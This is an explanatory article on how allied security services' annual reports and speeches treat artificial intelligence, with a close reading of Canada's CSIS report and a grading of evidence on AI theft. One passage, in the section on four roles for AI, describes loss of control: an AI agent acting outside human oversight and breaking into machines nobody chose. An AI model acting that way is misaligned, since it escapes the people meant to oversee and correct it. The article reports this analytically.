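# What allied security services say about artificial intelligence in their public threat reports

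## Which services publish threat reports and how the reports are written

Security services protect a country against spies, terrorists, saboteurs and covert interference by other states. Intelligence services collect secret information about events abroad, and some organisations do both jobs. Most of what they learn stays classified, but in many democracies they give the public a yearly account of the threats they see. Some services publish a long report and send it to parliament, while in others the head gives a speech. In Australia, directors-general of the security service, ASIO, rarely spoke outside closed briefings before its head, Mike Burgess, gave a first public threat assessment in 2020, according to The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026).

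These reports now cover artificial intelligence, though usually only briefly. The value of a passage on AI as evidence depends a good deal on who wrote it, under what restrictions, and whether it describes last year's cases or forecasts the next decade.

"Allied" services here are those that work with the United States as partners. The closest partners belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The term also covers European services that exchange intelligence with Washington and with one another. It does not require a treaty, so it includes the service of neutral Austria. Partners do not always agree. Simone Smit, who heads the Dutch civilian service, wrote in the foreword to its latest report that American military action in Venezuela and Iran has long-term consequences for Dutch security that are still unclear.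 The Strategist's *Ten issues facing the new director-general of national intelligence* says the exchange of assessments among the Five Eyes is in question because the Trump administration publicly asserts control over what American agencies conclude.

Allied services share intelligence, so when two of them make the same claim, they may have drawn it from the same intercepted message or informant. The second report therefore does not necessarily provide independent evidence.

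### The services and what they publish

The Netherlands has two services, the civilian AIVD (General Intelligence and Security Service), which answers to the interior minister, and its military counterpart, the MIVD. The AIVD has six legal tasks: investigating people and organisations that pose a threat, vetting candidates for sensitive posts, promoting security measures, collecting intelligence about other countries, writing threat and risk analyses, and checking its files on specific people and organisations. The Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017 also requires it to account in public for the previous calendar year's work, as Heerma reminded parliament in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), the letter accompanying the report on 2025. The deadline is 1 May, according to the AIVD's *Beslisnota bij aanbiedingsbrieven Jaarverslag 2025* (2026),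 and the report came out on 23 April 2026. The defence minister had sent parliament the MIVD's report two days earlier with a covering letter, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026).

Germany's BfV (Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution) is a domestic service that monitors extremists and foreign spies, and had 4,649 staff in 2025. It produces its annual report with the interior ministry. In the foreword to the report on 2025, the minister, Alexander Dobrindt, calls the BfV and the offices of the federal states democracy's central early-warning system. The ministry and the BfV presented the report on 30 June 2026, the date of a press statement by the Social Democrats' home affairs spokesman, Fiedler (2026), *Angriffe auf unsere Demokratie nehmen zu*. A 60-page summary is available in English as BMI's *2025 Report on the Protection of the Constitution*.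 The ministry introduces the summary with police statistics, which show 85,837 politically motivated offences in 2025, more than a third of them propaganda offences. Such counts suit extremism better than AI, for which no comparable offence category exists. Austria's equivalent, the DSN (Directorate for State Protection and Intelligence), follows the German pattern and presented its own report on 4 May 2026, according to the interior ministry's magazine, Öffentliche Sicherheit (*Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025*, 2026).

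Two Canadian agencies publish threat reports. CSIS, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, investigates threats such as espionage, terrorism and foreign interference (covert, deceptive or threatening activity by a state to influence another country's politics or society). It publishes a Public Report every year. The director's introduction to the report on 2025, *Message from the Director*, is dated 1 May 2026. CSE, the Communications Security Establishment, intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. It publishes an annual report and, through its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a National Cyber Threat Assessment that looks about two years ahead. The edition for 2025 and 2026 appeared in October 2024.

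The law confines Australia's security service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), to seven "heads of security". *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025* (Burgess, 2025) goes through them in turn: espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system, and serious threats to border integrity. ASIO issues a conventional annual report under public finance law, such as the 2023–24 edition, but the text people quote is the Annual Threat Assessment, which is a speech. Burgess gave the latest, his seventh, on 24 June 2026.

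The Office of National Intelligence (ONI) writes intelligence assessments but does not publish a public threat assessment. It leads the ten agencies of Australia's intelligence community, and its head is the prime minister's principal adviser on intelligence, according to ONI's *We protect and advance Australia's interests*. ONI says it makes public its budget statements, a register of contracts, a parliamentary committee's yearly report on the agencies, and its director-general's appearances before a Senate committee. Freedom-of-information law does not apply to it, and only government officials can register to read its open-source reporting. The Strategist's *Developing a national intelligence threat assessment for Australia* (2021) noted that ONI's website held no intelligence assessments and proposed an annual one on the American model, but ONI still does not publish one.

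The Office of National Intelligence (ONI) carries ASIO's 2025 speech on its website, and a reader could mistake it for ONI's own view. In one opening statement to the Senate, ONI's head declined to discuss the domestic outlook because ASIO's head had already covered it. The National Intelligence Community's web page *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) likewise gives a two-sentence summary and a link. The nearest thing to an ONI outlook is the short statement that its director-general reads to senators a few times a year. In his last one, Andrew Shearer said he valued these sessions for the public accountability they provide (Shearer (2025), in *Senate Estimates*). On 25 May 2026 his successor, Klugman (2026), in *Senate Estimates*, mentioned AI only in a parenthesis, in the phrase "the promise and the risk of new technologies (including artificial intelligence)".

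MI5, Britain's domestic security and counterintelligence agency, also reports to the public in a yearly speech. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, McCallum (2022) described it as an "annual public update" on the threats and on MI5's response. In the latest speech, on 13 October 2026, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from the AI Security Institute (the government body that studies the risks of advanced models), the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). The centre is to write all-source assessments, which combine secret and open material, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). The assessments are for the government, and McCallum wants ministries to have one agreed view where they might otherwise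 have several.

### Four kinds of document

In an annual report, a security service publicly describes the threats it investigated and the work it did in the previous year. These reports are strongest on closed cases, because they describe events that courts and journalists can follow up. The AIVD, for example, reports that it issued at least eleven official notices about suspected jihadist violence in 2025 and that police made arrests based on them. It also reports sending 93 notices on all subjects to national and local partners, 20 more than in 2024. Outsiders can't tell from such a report how common a threat is, because the service chose the cases and the number of notices also depends on how many staff it had and what its partners asked for.

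The way the reports are produced also makes them late. The Berlin state office finalized the text of its report on 2025 in February 2026. The BfV presented the federal report at the end of June, when an incident from January 2025 was almost eighteen months old. This delay hardly matters for a chapter on a long-established extremist party, but it matters for AI because a passage about what hackers could do with models in early 2025 reached readers when those models were already several generations behind.

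AI has no chapter of its own in the MIVD and AIVD reports, which are organised by region and theme, so it gets a few sentences in several places. The MIVD begins with Russia. The AIVD has chapters on extremism, criminal networks, state interference, cyber threats, Russia, China, political intelligence and weapons proliferation, and it explains that technology bears on every kind of threat in the report. AI therefore comes up more often than the chapter headings suggest, although counting the mentions would overstate how much the service has to tell about it.

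An annual threat speech is more current and more loosely worded than a written report. One named person is answerable for it, and it can include an announcement, as MI5's did in October. It also has several audiences. The Strategist's commentary on ASIO's June 2026 address lists Burgess's audiences as foreign spies, the government, holders of security clearances, private investigators who might take a foreign client, journalists, possible recruits and the public. He had a message for each, including confirmation to one foreign government that ASIO had confronted its intelligence service over an attempt to cultivate an Australian. Sentences written to deter or recruit are evidence of what a director wants people to believe, and often of what the service knows, but a listener cannot always tell the two apart.

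Omissions from a speech are hard to interpret. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, praised McCallum's attention to AI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), but objected that he had mentioned polarising algorithms only in passing and never used the word "hate". These omissions are weak evidence that MI5 has no interest in either subject, because McCallum had limited time and spent it on other things. Press accounts make speeches harder still to interpret, because reporters ask questions afterwards and tend to merge the answers with the prepared text.

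A special analysis covers one subject at length, outside the yearly cycle. The AIVD says it informs society through thematic analyses, brochures and cyber advisories. In 2025 it joined the MIVD and Germany's foreign intelligence service in making public that Russia had intensified its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. A special analysis has room to explain, for example, how a theft would work and which defence would stop it. However, a plausible method may not have been used in a real incident, and analyses do not always distinguish what was observed from what is only plausible.

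A forward-looking assessment is a published judgement of what is likely to happen, often worded on a fixed scale of probability. Burgess's 2025 annual threat speech consisted largely of such a judgement. He declassified parts of ASIO's outlook to 2030 and said a "Futures Team" had produced it using classified intelligence, open sources, outside experts and structured analytical techniques (set procedures that force analysts to test their assumptions). He compared the work to studying the climate, because the team looks for long-term shifts and does not forecast particular storms.

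Such modest forecasts are hard to prove wrong because they describe trends without dates or thresholds. Burgess conceded that ASIO's forecasts are not always right but named no misses. He listed five recent forecasts, including the growth of racist extremism and the radicalisation of young people, and said all had been correct. A fair test would need the full list of forecasts, written down beforehand, and most of that list is classified.

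### What secrecy does to the text

Dutch practice shows the restrictions unusually clearly. Ministers decide which countries and themes the AIVD and MIVD investigate and record the decision in the Integrated Intelligence and Security Directive (GA I&V in Dutch). The current directive is secret and runs to the end of 2026. The AIVD describes its research priorities in an annual plan letter, which a parliamentary motion requires to reach the house before 1 January (AIVD, 2025). Outsiders can therefore learn which subjects the service plans to take up, but they cannot see the directive behind them. Even the full directive would not show everything the services might investigate, because the law also lets them investigate threats it leaves out.

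A Dutch report might therefore not mention AI for at least three reasons: the service found nothing, it did not look, or it found something it is not allowed to publish. The Verfassungsschutz Berlin warns readers at the front of its report, on the page with the publisher's details, that the report does not mention every group under observation.

CSIS's director, Dan Rogers, says the service "is often limited in what it can say publicly". He says it aims to be accurate and open without exposing operations, and that it answers to Parliament and the review bodies for what it can't publish. Their findings are also partly secret, so the public has to trust oversight it can't fully check.

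An official note describes the MIVD's report as an unclassified account of its intelligence investigations (MIVD). The Strategist's 2021 article describes how Australian analysts could turn classified judgements into a public text. They would use what is already public on a subject as a guide to what they can safely print, and remove anything that reveals a source or a technique. Where they could not make the evidence safe to publish, they would publish only the conclusion. A conclusion published without evidence may therefore rest on excellent intelligence or on very little, and readers cannot tell which from the report.

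Services and ministers also use the reports to influence readers. CSIS hopes to make Canadians more resilient, which favours examples that teach a lesson. Dobrindt uses the foreword of the German report to argue for more staff, better technology and wider powers for the BfV. The AIVD writes that it can deepen its work with private companies only if the law allows it, in a year when the government is revising that law. These aims are a reason to give more weight to an arrest or a named victim than to an adjective such as "unprecedented", though they don't make the cases false.

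### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts are seldom certain, and one reader may take "likely" to mean a 55 per cent chance while another takes it to mean 90 per cent. Some governments therefore publish scales that define such words. British analysts use a scale on which "likely" or "probable" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent.

Australia's terrorism threat level uses such wording. It has five steps: not expected, possible, probable, expected and certain. ASIO raised the level from "possible" to "probable" in August 2024, and Burgess said then that this meant a better than even chance of an attack, or of planning for one, within twelve months. On 14 December 2025 gunmen attacked a Jewish gathering at Bondi Beach. In ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), Burgess told senators that "probable" means just that, and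 that the country was right to feel shock but should not have been surprised. His reasoning holds, but one attack cannot show that the estimate was well judged, because it would have seemed to confirm an estimate of either 51 or 95 per cent.

By the following June, ASIO's chief was himself dissatisfied with the scale. He said in a speech that "probable" did not capture "concurrent, cascading and compounding threats", according to a Reuters story published by FBC News, *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (2026). He could not raise the level to "expected", the fourth step, because it applies only when ASIO knows of a specific attack, whereas the lower steps measure likelihood. ASIO is discussing a reform of the scale with the Department of Home Affairs.

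Most statements about AI in these publications are not tied to a probability scale. In his 2025 speech, Burgess forecast that more security surprises were "likely" in the second half of the decade than in the first, and judged that foreign hackers were "almost certainly" already mapping Australian infrastructure networks, but he attached no percentage to either claim. Where a service has published a scale and applied it to AI, the claim is more precise and easier to check against later events.

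### Four roles for AI

A threat report can discuss AI as something foreign states try to steal, a tool adversaries use, a tool the service itself uses, or a danger in its own right.

The AIVD's report on 2025 uses its own scheme, which is close to the first three and describes technology as a crown jewel, a weapon and a shield. The crown jewels are knowledge and products that foreign states want and cannot get elsewhere at the same level. The AIVD applies this term to advanced Dutch technology in general and does not single out AI. For AI, the crown jewels could be research, specialised chips, or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies the weights has the model. The AIVD does name AI as a weapon. It says generative AI, which produces text, code, images, sound or video, allows people with limited technical knowledge to automate a growing part of a cyberattack.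 The shield is the same technology automating a growing part of the defence. This category is slightly wider than a service's own use of AI, since a bank or a hospital can also defend itself this way, but the AIVD adds that it intends to adopt relevant technologies early for its own work and has set up a science and technology office to steer this.

The established term for the weapon role is adversary misuse, which means harm done by people or states who use AI as a tool. The fourth role is called loss of control, which means harm from an AI system that acts outside human oversight, whether or not anyone intended it. Misuse has a culprit with a motive, and security services exist to find such people. A list of duties like ASIO's seven heads has no obvious place for harm without a human culprit, which may be one reason why services seldom discuss loss of control. Misuse can also turn into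 loss of control, for example if a hacker launches an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out steps by itself, and it goes on to break into machines that the hacker never chose.

McCallum's October 2026 speech included both reported cases and warnings, with very different levels of evidence. He said MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but gave no names or numbers. The misuse that worries him most, help with biological weapons, has not happened yet. *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary published by Al-Monitor, says he also described AI as a risk in itself. He cited no case of this and gave no probability. His argument rested on the lack of precedent, since human history offers no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are".

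## How much the annual reports say about AI: a close reading of Canada's

When a newspaper quotes a sentence about AI from an annual report, readers can't tell whether it came from a whole chapter on the subject or from half a line in a list. The only way to find out is to read the whole report. Canada's is a good choice for this because it is only 49 pages long and because CSIS reuses enough wording from year to year that changes stand out.

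Public Report 2025 (CSIS, 2026) mentions AI or deepfakes (images, sound or video fabricated with AI) in four passages. The count covers everything from the director's message to the contact details on the last page, and treats neighbouring sentences on one page as a single passage.

| Page | Chapter | What CSIS writes | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Foreign interference and espionage | Proxies for Russia make their own versions of Kremlin messaging with AI and social media | Adversary's tool |
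| 17 | The same chapter, in a box on transnational repression | "Targeted deepfakes" are among the digital methods that states use against critics abroad | Adversary's tool |
| 26 | Economic and research security | AI, quantum computing and biotechnology are crucial to Canada's economic security and sovereignty | Asset to protect |
| 27 | The same chapter, in a box on sensitive technology | AI is an example of what stands on the government's Sensitive Technology List | Asset to protect |

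The four mentions total fewer than a hundred words. In each, AI is one item in a list, three times introduced by "such as", and it is never the subject of a sentence.

### The four passages

The sentence on Russia is the strongest as evidence, because CSIS ties the use of AI to a state and a purpose. CSIS writes that since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people working for Russia have run several influence operations to discredit Ottawa's position on the war. It says their proxies repeat the Kremlin's messages or generate new versions with "powerful new technologies, such as artificial intelligence (AI) and social media". CSIS gives no example and groups AI with social media, so it is unclear how much of the work AI did. AI may have written most of the posts, or drawn a few pictures for one campaign out of several.

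CSIS mentions deepfakes on page 17 in a general description of transnational repression, which means a government's harassment of its critics in other countries. It lists six groups of tactics, from physical violence to extortion, and puts deepfakes in the digital group, between cyberbullying and online defamation. It does not claim that any state used a deepfake against someone in Canada in 2025.

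CSIS gives specifics when it has a case it can publish, as it does two pages earlier. In July 2025 the Handala Hack Team, which several security firms link to Iranian intelligence, claimed to have hacked Iran International, a broadcaster critical of Tehran. It then posted a Canadian resident's driving licence, residence card and passport details online, and within days that person began receiving hundreds of violent threats. CSIS gives the date, perpetrator, victim and consequence, but does not mention AI.

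In the chapter on research security, CSIS treats AI as something Canada owns and could lose. It warns on page 26 that the loss of intellectual property in AI and similar fields would weaken the economy and strengthen "threat actors", but the passage names no state and describes no attempted theft. The box on page 27 connects AI to CSIS's routine work. The Sensitive Technology List covers eleven broad areas in which a technology could weaken Canadian or allied forces and intelligence services, or strengthen an adversary's. CSIS reviews federal research funding for national security concerns of this kind. It does not report how many of the projects involved AI, or break down by technology the 1,106 notices of foreign investment it screened in 2025.

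The total depends somewhat on the counting rule. On page 20 CSIS names "advanced and emerging technologies" among the conditions that favour extremism, and on page 33 it mentions "new technologies" in connection with hacking. A reader could take either phrase to include AI. Near the front CSIS also reproduces an alert about competitions in which Chinese organisers invite foreign start-ups to pitch their inventions. One Chinese city accepted only pitches in seven technologies, and the alert names four of them, none of which is AI. Counting these three passages would raise the total to seven, and treating the two research passages as one would lower it to three.

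### The chapters without AI

CSIS does not mention AI in the chapter on cyber security (pages 32 to 34), where a reader would most expect to find it. It writes there about Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that broke into telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere, as well as Russian military hackers and ransomware. It also explains that a commercial market now gives more people access to hacking tools, a point where many writers would have mentioned AI.

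The page on the April 2025 general election describes the work of the federal task force that watched for interference, which CSIS chaired, but it doesn't mention AI either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), however, opens with the judgement that hostile actors increasingly use AI tools to try to interfere in elections around the world, and that the tools have become more powerful and easier to use over two years. The two accounts do not contradict each other, since the Centre was describing a worldwide trend and CSIS one Canadian vote. They may also reflect a division of labour. The Centre belongs to CSE, whose *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) has a separate chapter on AI of about five pages, starting on page 45. If CSIS leaves the technical side to CSE, its own cyber chapter is weak evidence that it lacks interest in AI.

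The chapters on violent extremism and weapons proliferation do not mention AI either. The closing pages, from 38 on, cover outreach, oversight and staff. CSIS reports that it held roundtables on neurotechnology and "cognitive warfare", and that it is considering "the use of technology" to handle a large volume of requests for personal files. The report does not say whether CSIS uses AI in its own investigations.

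No passage is about an AI system that acts on its own. The Canadian law that defines CSIS's work lists espionage and sabotage, foreign interference, terrorism and violent extremism, and subversion. These threats, like those in ASIO's seven heads of security, involve people acting with a purpose.

### Comparison with the reports on 2023 and 2024

CSIS (2024) gave AI far more room in its report on 2023, mentioning it in seven places. One was a two-page spread with its own entry in the table of contents, "Focus on Cyber: Navigating AI Technologies". That spread has about 350 words, more than three times as many as all the mentions of AI in the report on 2025 combined. In it CSIS explained what a deepfake is and predicted that attacks on infrastructure and public services would increase as adversaries adopted AI. It also wrote that AI could help its own officers sort large amounts of data and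 detect threats, a use missing from the report on 2025.

The other six passages were also more varied than those in the report on 2025. Vanessa Lloyd, the deputy director of operations, wrote that advances in technology and AI gave hostile states and violent extremists "capabilities never before thought possible" (page 26). CSIS named China as a state with a particular interest in AI (page 30) and described a public meeting in California at which the heads of the Five Eyes' domestic services discussed the theft of such technologies (page 35). It said hackers were using AI to make their attacks more sophisticated (page 39). In the chapter on outreach, it described a May 2023 workshop on deepfakes with eight outside experts.

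On page 40 CSIS described a 2023 campaign that used deepfakes. A network of automated social media accounts, allegedly linked to China, accused Canadian politicians of criminal and immoral behaviour and made the accusations appear to come from a Chinese-Canadian critic of the Communist Party. CSIS did not report how many people saw or believed the deepfakes, but it described an operation with identifiable targets, which none of the four later passages does.

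Raw totals exaggerate the decline in mentions of AI because the report on 2023 was longer than the report on 2025. It has 80 pages, some of them filled by photographs of Canadian landscapes, and in CSIS's *Release of 2023 Public Report* (2024) the director called it the most comprehensive to date. AI came up about once every eleven pages in the report on 2023 and once every twelve in the report on 2025. But the passages on AI became shorter and less detailed, and AI no longer had its own heading.

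The cyber chapter in the report on 2023 included a sentence about hackers using AI, which the report on 2025 omits. The later report repeats the next sentence word for word, saying that Canada's cyber threat environment keeps changing "with the development of new technologies". The AI sentence probably disappeared because an editor shortened the chapter, which no longer goes through the hostile countries one by one, and not because CSIS concluded that hackers had stopped using AI. The report on 2025 also leaves out the essays by senior officials, where Lloyd had made her remark.

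The dedicated section was already gone a year earlier. The table of contents in CSIS's *Rapport public du SCRS 2024* (2025), the French edition, has no heading on AI. In his director's message, however, Dan Rogers wrote that encryption and generative AI could help Canada grow while "equipping those who would seek to do us harm". The main chapter, CSIS's *Intelligence operations*, includes a history of the service's first forty years that mentions AI and quantum computing as reasons why threats now change faster. Rogers's message for 2025 covered arrests, budgets, foreign partners and workplace conduct, and did not mention AI.

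The reports are older than their release dates suggest. The report on 2024 is dated March 2025 inside, but the government tabled it in Parliament on 13 June, according to Public Safety Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), and CSIS (2025) issued its release statement five days later. Comparing editions therefore shows what CSIS chose to print each spring about the previous year. CSIS printed less about AI in spring 2026 than in spring 2024, while AI tools improved over the same period, according to the Cyber Centre.

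### The Dutch and German reports beside Canada's

Like the Canadian report, the AIVD's report on 2025 spreads a few sentences on AI over several chapters. But the AIVD uses a scheme of crown jewel, weapon and shield, which shows readers how those sentences fit together. CSIS gives no such scheme, so readers have to work out that the AI on page 16 is a weapon and the AI on page 26 is a possession.

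Germany's report is harder to compare. Even its English summary is longer than CSIS's full report. A passage on AI appears in the summary only if the BfV and the ministry included it in the German original and then kept it when they shortened the text. A count based on the English text would reflect both decisions together.

### What a count can show

The order of topics in a report can be informative. In its report on 2024, CSIS put religiously motivated extremism ahead of ideologically motivated extremism, after several years of the opposite order. The national security scholar Stephanie Carvin pointed this out, and Insight Monitor's *From CSIS to Crypto*, an issue of a newsletter on terrorist financing, called it a "soft signal" that agreed with the newsletter's own data. CSIS's figures also showed arrests of religiously motivated extremists rising from 6 in 2022 to 16 in 2023.

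By the same reasoning, where AI appears in the report on 2025 suggests that CSIS presents it to the public as part of two older problems, foreign interference and the loss of research, rather than as its own category of threat. But there are no arrest figures for AI that an outsider could use to check this.

The length of a passage is a poor guide to how much its subject worries CSIS. The report has about a page on the rules under which CSIS staff and informants may commit acts that would otherwise be crimes, including figures that the minister must publish by law. That page and the plan to make the workplace accessible to employees with disabilities are both longer than the report's discussion of AI.

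Counting passages also gives strong and weak ones equal weight. Lloyd's remark about unheard-of capabilities, for which she gave no example, adds one to the total for 2023, and so does the campaign against Canadian politicians, which was a real event.

The largest gap in the public reports is classified work, and documents released later suggest how much is left out. In May 2023 a fake picture of dark smoke near the Pentagon spread on social media and briefly pushed down share prices. The Integrated Terrorism Assessment Centre, which is part of CSIS, responded with an analysis warning that extremists who lack the means for an attack could use AI to fake one. It called deepfakes "a persistent threat to public safety", according to CKPG Today's *AI-generated hoaxes pose a ‘persistent threat’ to public safety* (2023). The extremism chapter of the public report for 2023 does not mention AI, and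 the analysis became public only through an access-to-information request.

CSIS wrote a brief on AI in July 2021 and marked it for its own staff only. The service expected China, Russia and others to "pursue Canada's AI through all available vectors", including state-sponsored investment and covert operatives, Global News reported after The Canadian Press obtained the text. The public report on 2025 is vaguer, since neither of its two passages on AI as an asset names a country that wants it. In a Top Secret assessment of February 2023, CSIS (2023) described emerging disruptive technologies as a "fast-developing new frontier" that would make investigations harder over the coming decade. CSIS also produces a secret counterpart to its public report. CSIS's *Threat Summary Report (TSR) 2023* (2023), which a public inquiry into foreign interference released in part, covers espionage, interference,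 economic security, cyber threats and terrorism for readers with the highest clearance.

Some of CSIS's interest in AI was public, yet the annual report barely reflects it. *Understanding National Security Threats Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Xu, Qereshniku and colleagues, 2023), a study prepared for CSIS at the University of British Columbia, devotes some sixteen pages to the threats alone and further chapters to the service's legal powers and Canadians' rights. These documents, all from 2023 or earlier, show that CSIS was studying AI well beyond what its annual reports covered, but how much it writes about AI in secret today is unknown.

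## Theft of AI knowledge: what the annual reports document

The Dutch, German and Canadian security services have all counted AI among the technologies that foreign states want or could exploit, and all three describe how such states obtain technology. But the services document very little theft of AI itself. The sections on espionage, hacking and technology in their latest annual reports don't name any AI company as a victim or describe any theft of model weights.

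Claims about theft differ in how much a reader could check. The weakest is a listing, which names AI among the technologies a state wants. A description of a method explains how a state obtains technology, and a company can act on it even without an example. A case is an actual attempt with at least some particulars, such as a date, a culprit or a victim. The strongest claim would name an AI company or laboratory that lost something, or establish that someone copied its model weights. A service may report good cases of technology theft but offer only a listing on AI, so the two are worth grading separately.

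### The Dutch reports on 2024 and 2025

The AIVD explained China's motive most clearly in its report on 2024. It wrote that China needs advanced knowledge because it wants a leading role in AI, robotics, quantum technology, agricultural technology and drug development, and because it is modernising and enlarging its armed forces. These aims serve a longer-term plan of China's leader, Xi Jinping, who wants the country, by its centenary as a People's Republic in 2049, to depend as little as possible on others and to have others depend on it. The AIVD called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security and to knowledge security, the Dutch term for protecting research and technology from unwanted transfer abroad.

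The AIVD then reported that in 2024 China recruited Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies and carried out very advanced cyberattacks on such companies, which caused the Netherlands a lot of trouble. This description covered all the technologies on its list, not just AI. The victims may have included an AI developer, but they may also have included a seed breeder, since the list includes agricultural technology.

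The best-documented Chinese hack in that report involved a Dutch defence network, not commercial technology. The AIVD and the MIVD found Chinese malware there and, for the first time, directly and publicly blamed the Chinese state for a cyberattack on such a network. The AIVD took the attack as evidence that China meant to spy on the Dutch government and on political targets.

In the report on 2025, the chapters on technology and on China no longer include a list of coveted technologies with AI on it. Simone Smit, head of the AIVD, writes in the foreword that China's threat to Dutch knowledge both broadened and deepened during the year. The AIVD explains both terms in the China chapter. The threat is broader because China, in addition to pursuing advanced knowledge, exploits other countries' economic dependence on it, for example by restricting exports of rare earth metals after the United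 States announced tariffs. The threat is deeper because the Chinese cyber programme is so large and advanced that the Netherlands and its allies probably detect and repel only a small part of the attacks in time.

So the phrase does not refer to a count of thefts. The lack of a published case of AI theft also does not show that none has occurred, because a service that expects to miss most attacks would probably miss some thefts of AI too.

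In its chapter on technology, the AIVD reports that it and the MIVD disrupted several attempts to acquire knowledge or technology in 2025. Their investigations also gave insight into disguised investments, the evasion of export restrictions, and the theft of trade secrets through espionage, including by hacking. The AIVD does not say how many attempts there were, which states were behind them or what the targets made, so readers cannot tell whether any of them involved AI.

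The AIVD mentions AI by name once in its China chapter, when it discusses the Chinese program DeepSeek. It says that DeepSeek surprised the world by matching the most advanced Western programs, although its developers used less advanced chips. The AIVD cites this as an example of what China can achieve even in fields where it lags behind, and does not accuse the developers of stealing anything. It also writes that China develops much of its knowledge itself through high-quality research. Both remarks count against the idea that Chinese progress in AI rests mainly on theft.

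The lag in this example is in making very advanced chips, which matters to the Netherlands because the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. However, the China chapter does not mention ASML and reports no theft from a chip company. It singles out telecommunications as an important target for Chinese hackers, an industry where the group Salt Typhoon went unnoticed for almost two years.

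### The German report on 2025

The BfV writes that technologies with military uses, such as AI and quantum technology, are a particular focus of foreign attempts at procurement. This is a stronger claim about AI than either Dutch report makes, because it describes what states do, while the Dutch list was about what China wants. The claim is one sentence in the overview that opens the espionage chapter, and that sentence gives no country, date or example.

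Forty pages later, the BfV describes procurement country by country and does not mention AI. It says that Chinese military procurement in Germany currently concentrates on satellite technology and advanced maritime technology. It noticed more Russian interest in 2025 in goods for the conventional arms industry and for maritime purposes. The two passages are compatible if the overview also covers knowledge and the later pages mostly cover goods, because much of AI consists of software and expertise, which don't pass through customs. The BfV does not explain the difference, and readers who saw only the overview would overestimate how much evidence on AI follows.

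In its account of how China transfers technology, the BfV lists quantum technology, AI, biotechnology, hypersonics and surveillance technology as fields that China also opens to its military and arms industry. The Chinese leadership calls this policy civil-military fusion. It is why a domestic security service takes an interest in civilian AI research at universities.

German courts have ruled on several of the BfV's cases, which makes them the best documented in these reports, but none of the cases in the agency's summary of the year's results is about AI. In September 2025 a court in Dresden sentenced Jian G., a former assistant to the German politician Maximilian Krah, to four years and nine months in prison for spying for China. He had infiltrated groups of Chinese dissidents and collected sensitive documents from the European Parliament. A month earlier, federal prosecutors had charged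 an American who used to work at a US base in Germany with offering information to Chinese officials. Two trials over illegal exports ended in convictions, which were not yet final when the report went to press. One involved maritime equipment for the Russian military, and the other involved electronic components and laboratory supplies that reached Russia partly through Hong Kong.

The same chapter describes a hack that is closer to industrial espionage. APT 28, a Russian military intelligence hacking group, broke into the email system of a German high-tech company and copied messages from its senior managers. The company and the authorities soon ended the attack together. The BfV does not name the company or say what it makes.

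The BfV also puts the yearly damage from cyberattacks and espionage in the hundreds of billions of euros. It does not break the figure down by technology or perpetrator, so readers cannot tell from it how much the theft of AI costs Germany, or whether it costs anything yet.

### Canada, and the grades side by side

CSIS names AI as a technology whose loss would strengthen Canada's adversaries and as an example from the government's list of sensitive technologies. In the same chapter, it warns that states exploit research partnerships and investment to obtain such technologies. The closest it comes to describing a case is a 2025 espionage alert about a person with links to Chinese intelligence who was targeting Canada's academic researchers. CSIS writes that it published the alert to disrupt this activity, but it does not name the person or the field of research in the annual report.

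| Report | What the service writes about AI by name | Closest thing to a case of technology theft | Grade for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVD, on 2024 | China wants a leading role in it | Cyberattacks on Dutch high-tech companies, none of them named | Method, shared with other technologies |
| AIVD, on 2025 | DeepSeek matched Western programs | Several disrupted attempts, field not given | None |
| BfV, on 2025 | It is a particular focus of procurement attempts | Russian hack of an unnamed high-tech company | Method, shared with other technologies |
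| CSIS, on 2025 | Its loss would strengthen adversaries | Alert about one person who targeted academics | Method, shared with other technologies |

The grades depend on a generous rule. A service gets credit for describing a method of stealing AI knowledge if the method appears in the same passage or chapter as a list that includes AI. Under a stricter rule requiring a method specific to AI, all four reports would drop to a listing or lower. None of them documents a case under either rule.

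The AIVD's report on 2025 contains the least about AI, although it includes more information about real attempts at theft than the report on 2024. This could be because the AIVD kept its findings on AI secret, or just as easily because it had few.

### How states obtain technology

Most of what the services publish on this subject is about methods, both legal and illegal. According to the AIVD, foreign states turn more to covert means as the Netherlands and the European Union get better at protecting their knowledge against legal but unwanted acquisition. If so, a new rule on takeovers should lead to more spying. The argument is plausible, but the AIVD gives no figures for it.

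**Joint research** usually begins openly, when a Western university admits a Chinese student or visiting scientist or signs an agreement with a Chinese partner. The visitors then learn by working on the project. The AIVD says that China sends students and researchers to the West to gain knowledge they can later apply or develop at home, and that it also hires Western researchers.

According to the BfV, the Chinese state gets scientists to share what they learn by offering them money and better careers in China. It also binds some of them by contract, for instance through scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, a state body that pays for study abroad. If that fails, it can apply political pressure or use its intelligence services. With German and other foreign scientists, it relies on long-standing acquaintances or payment. The BfV complains that German research institutions often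 know too little about these risks.

CSIS writes that state actors often obscure their identity when they propose research agreements with leading Canadian companies and universities. An agreement gives them direct access to new inventions and to the people who understand them.

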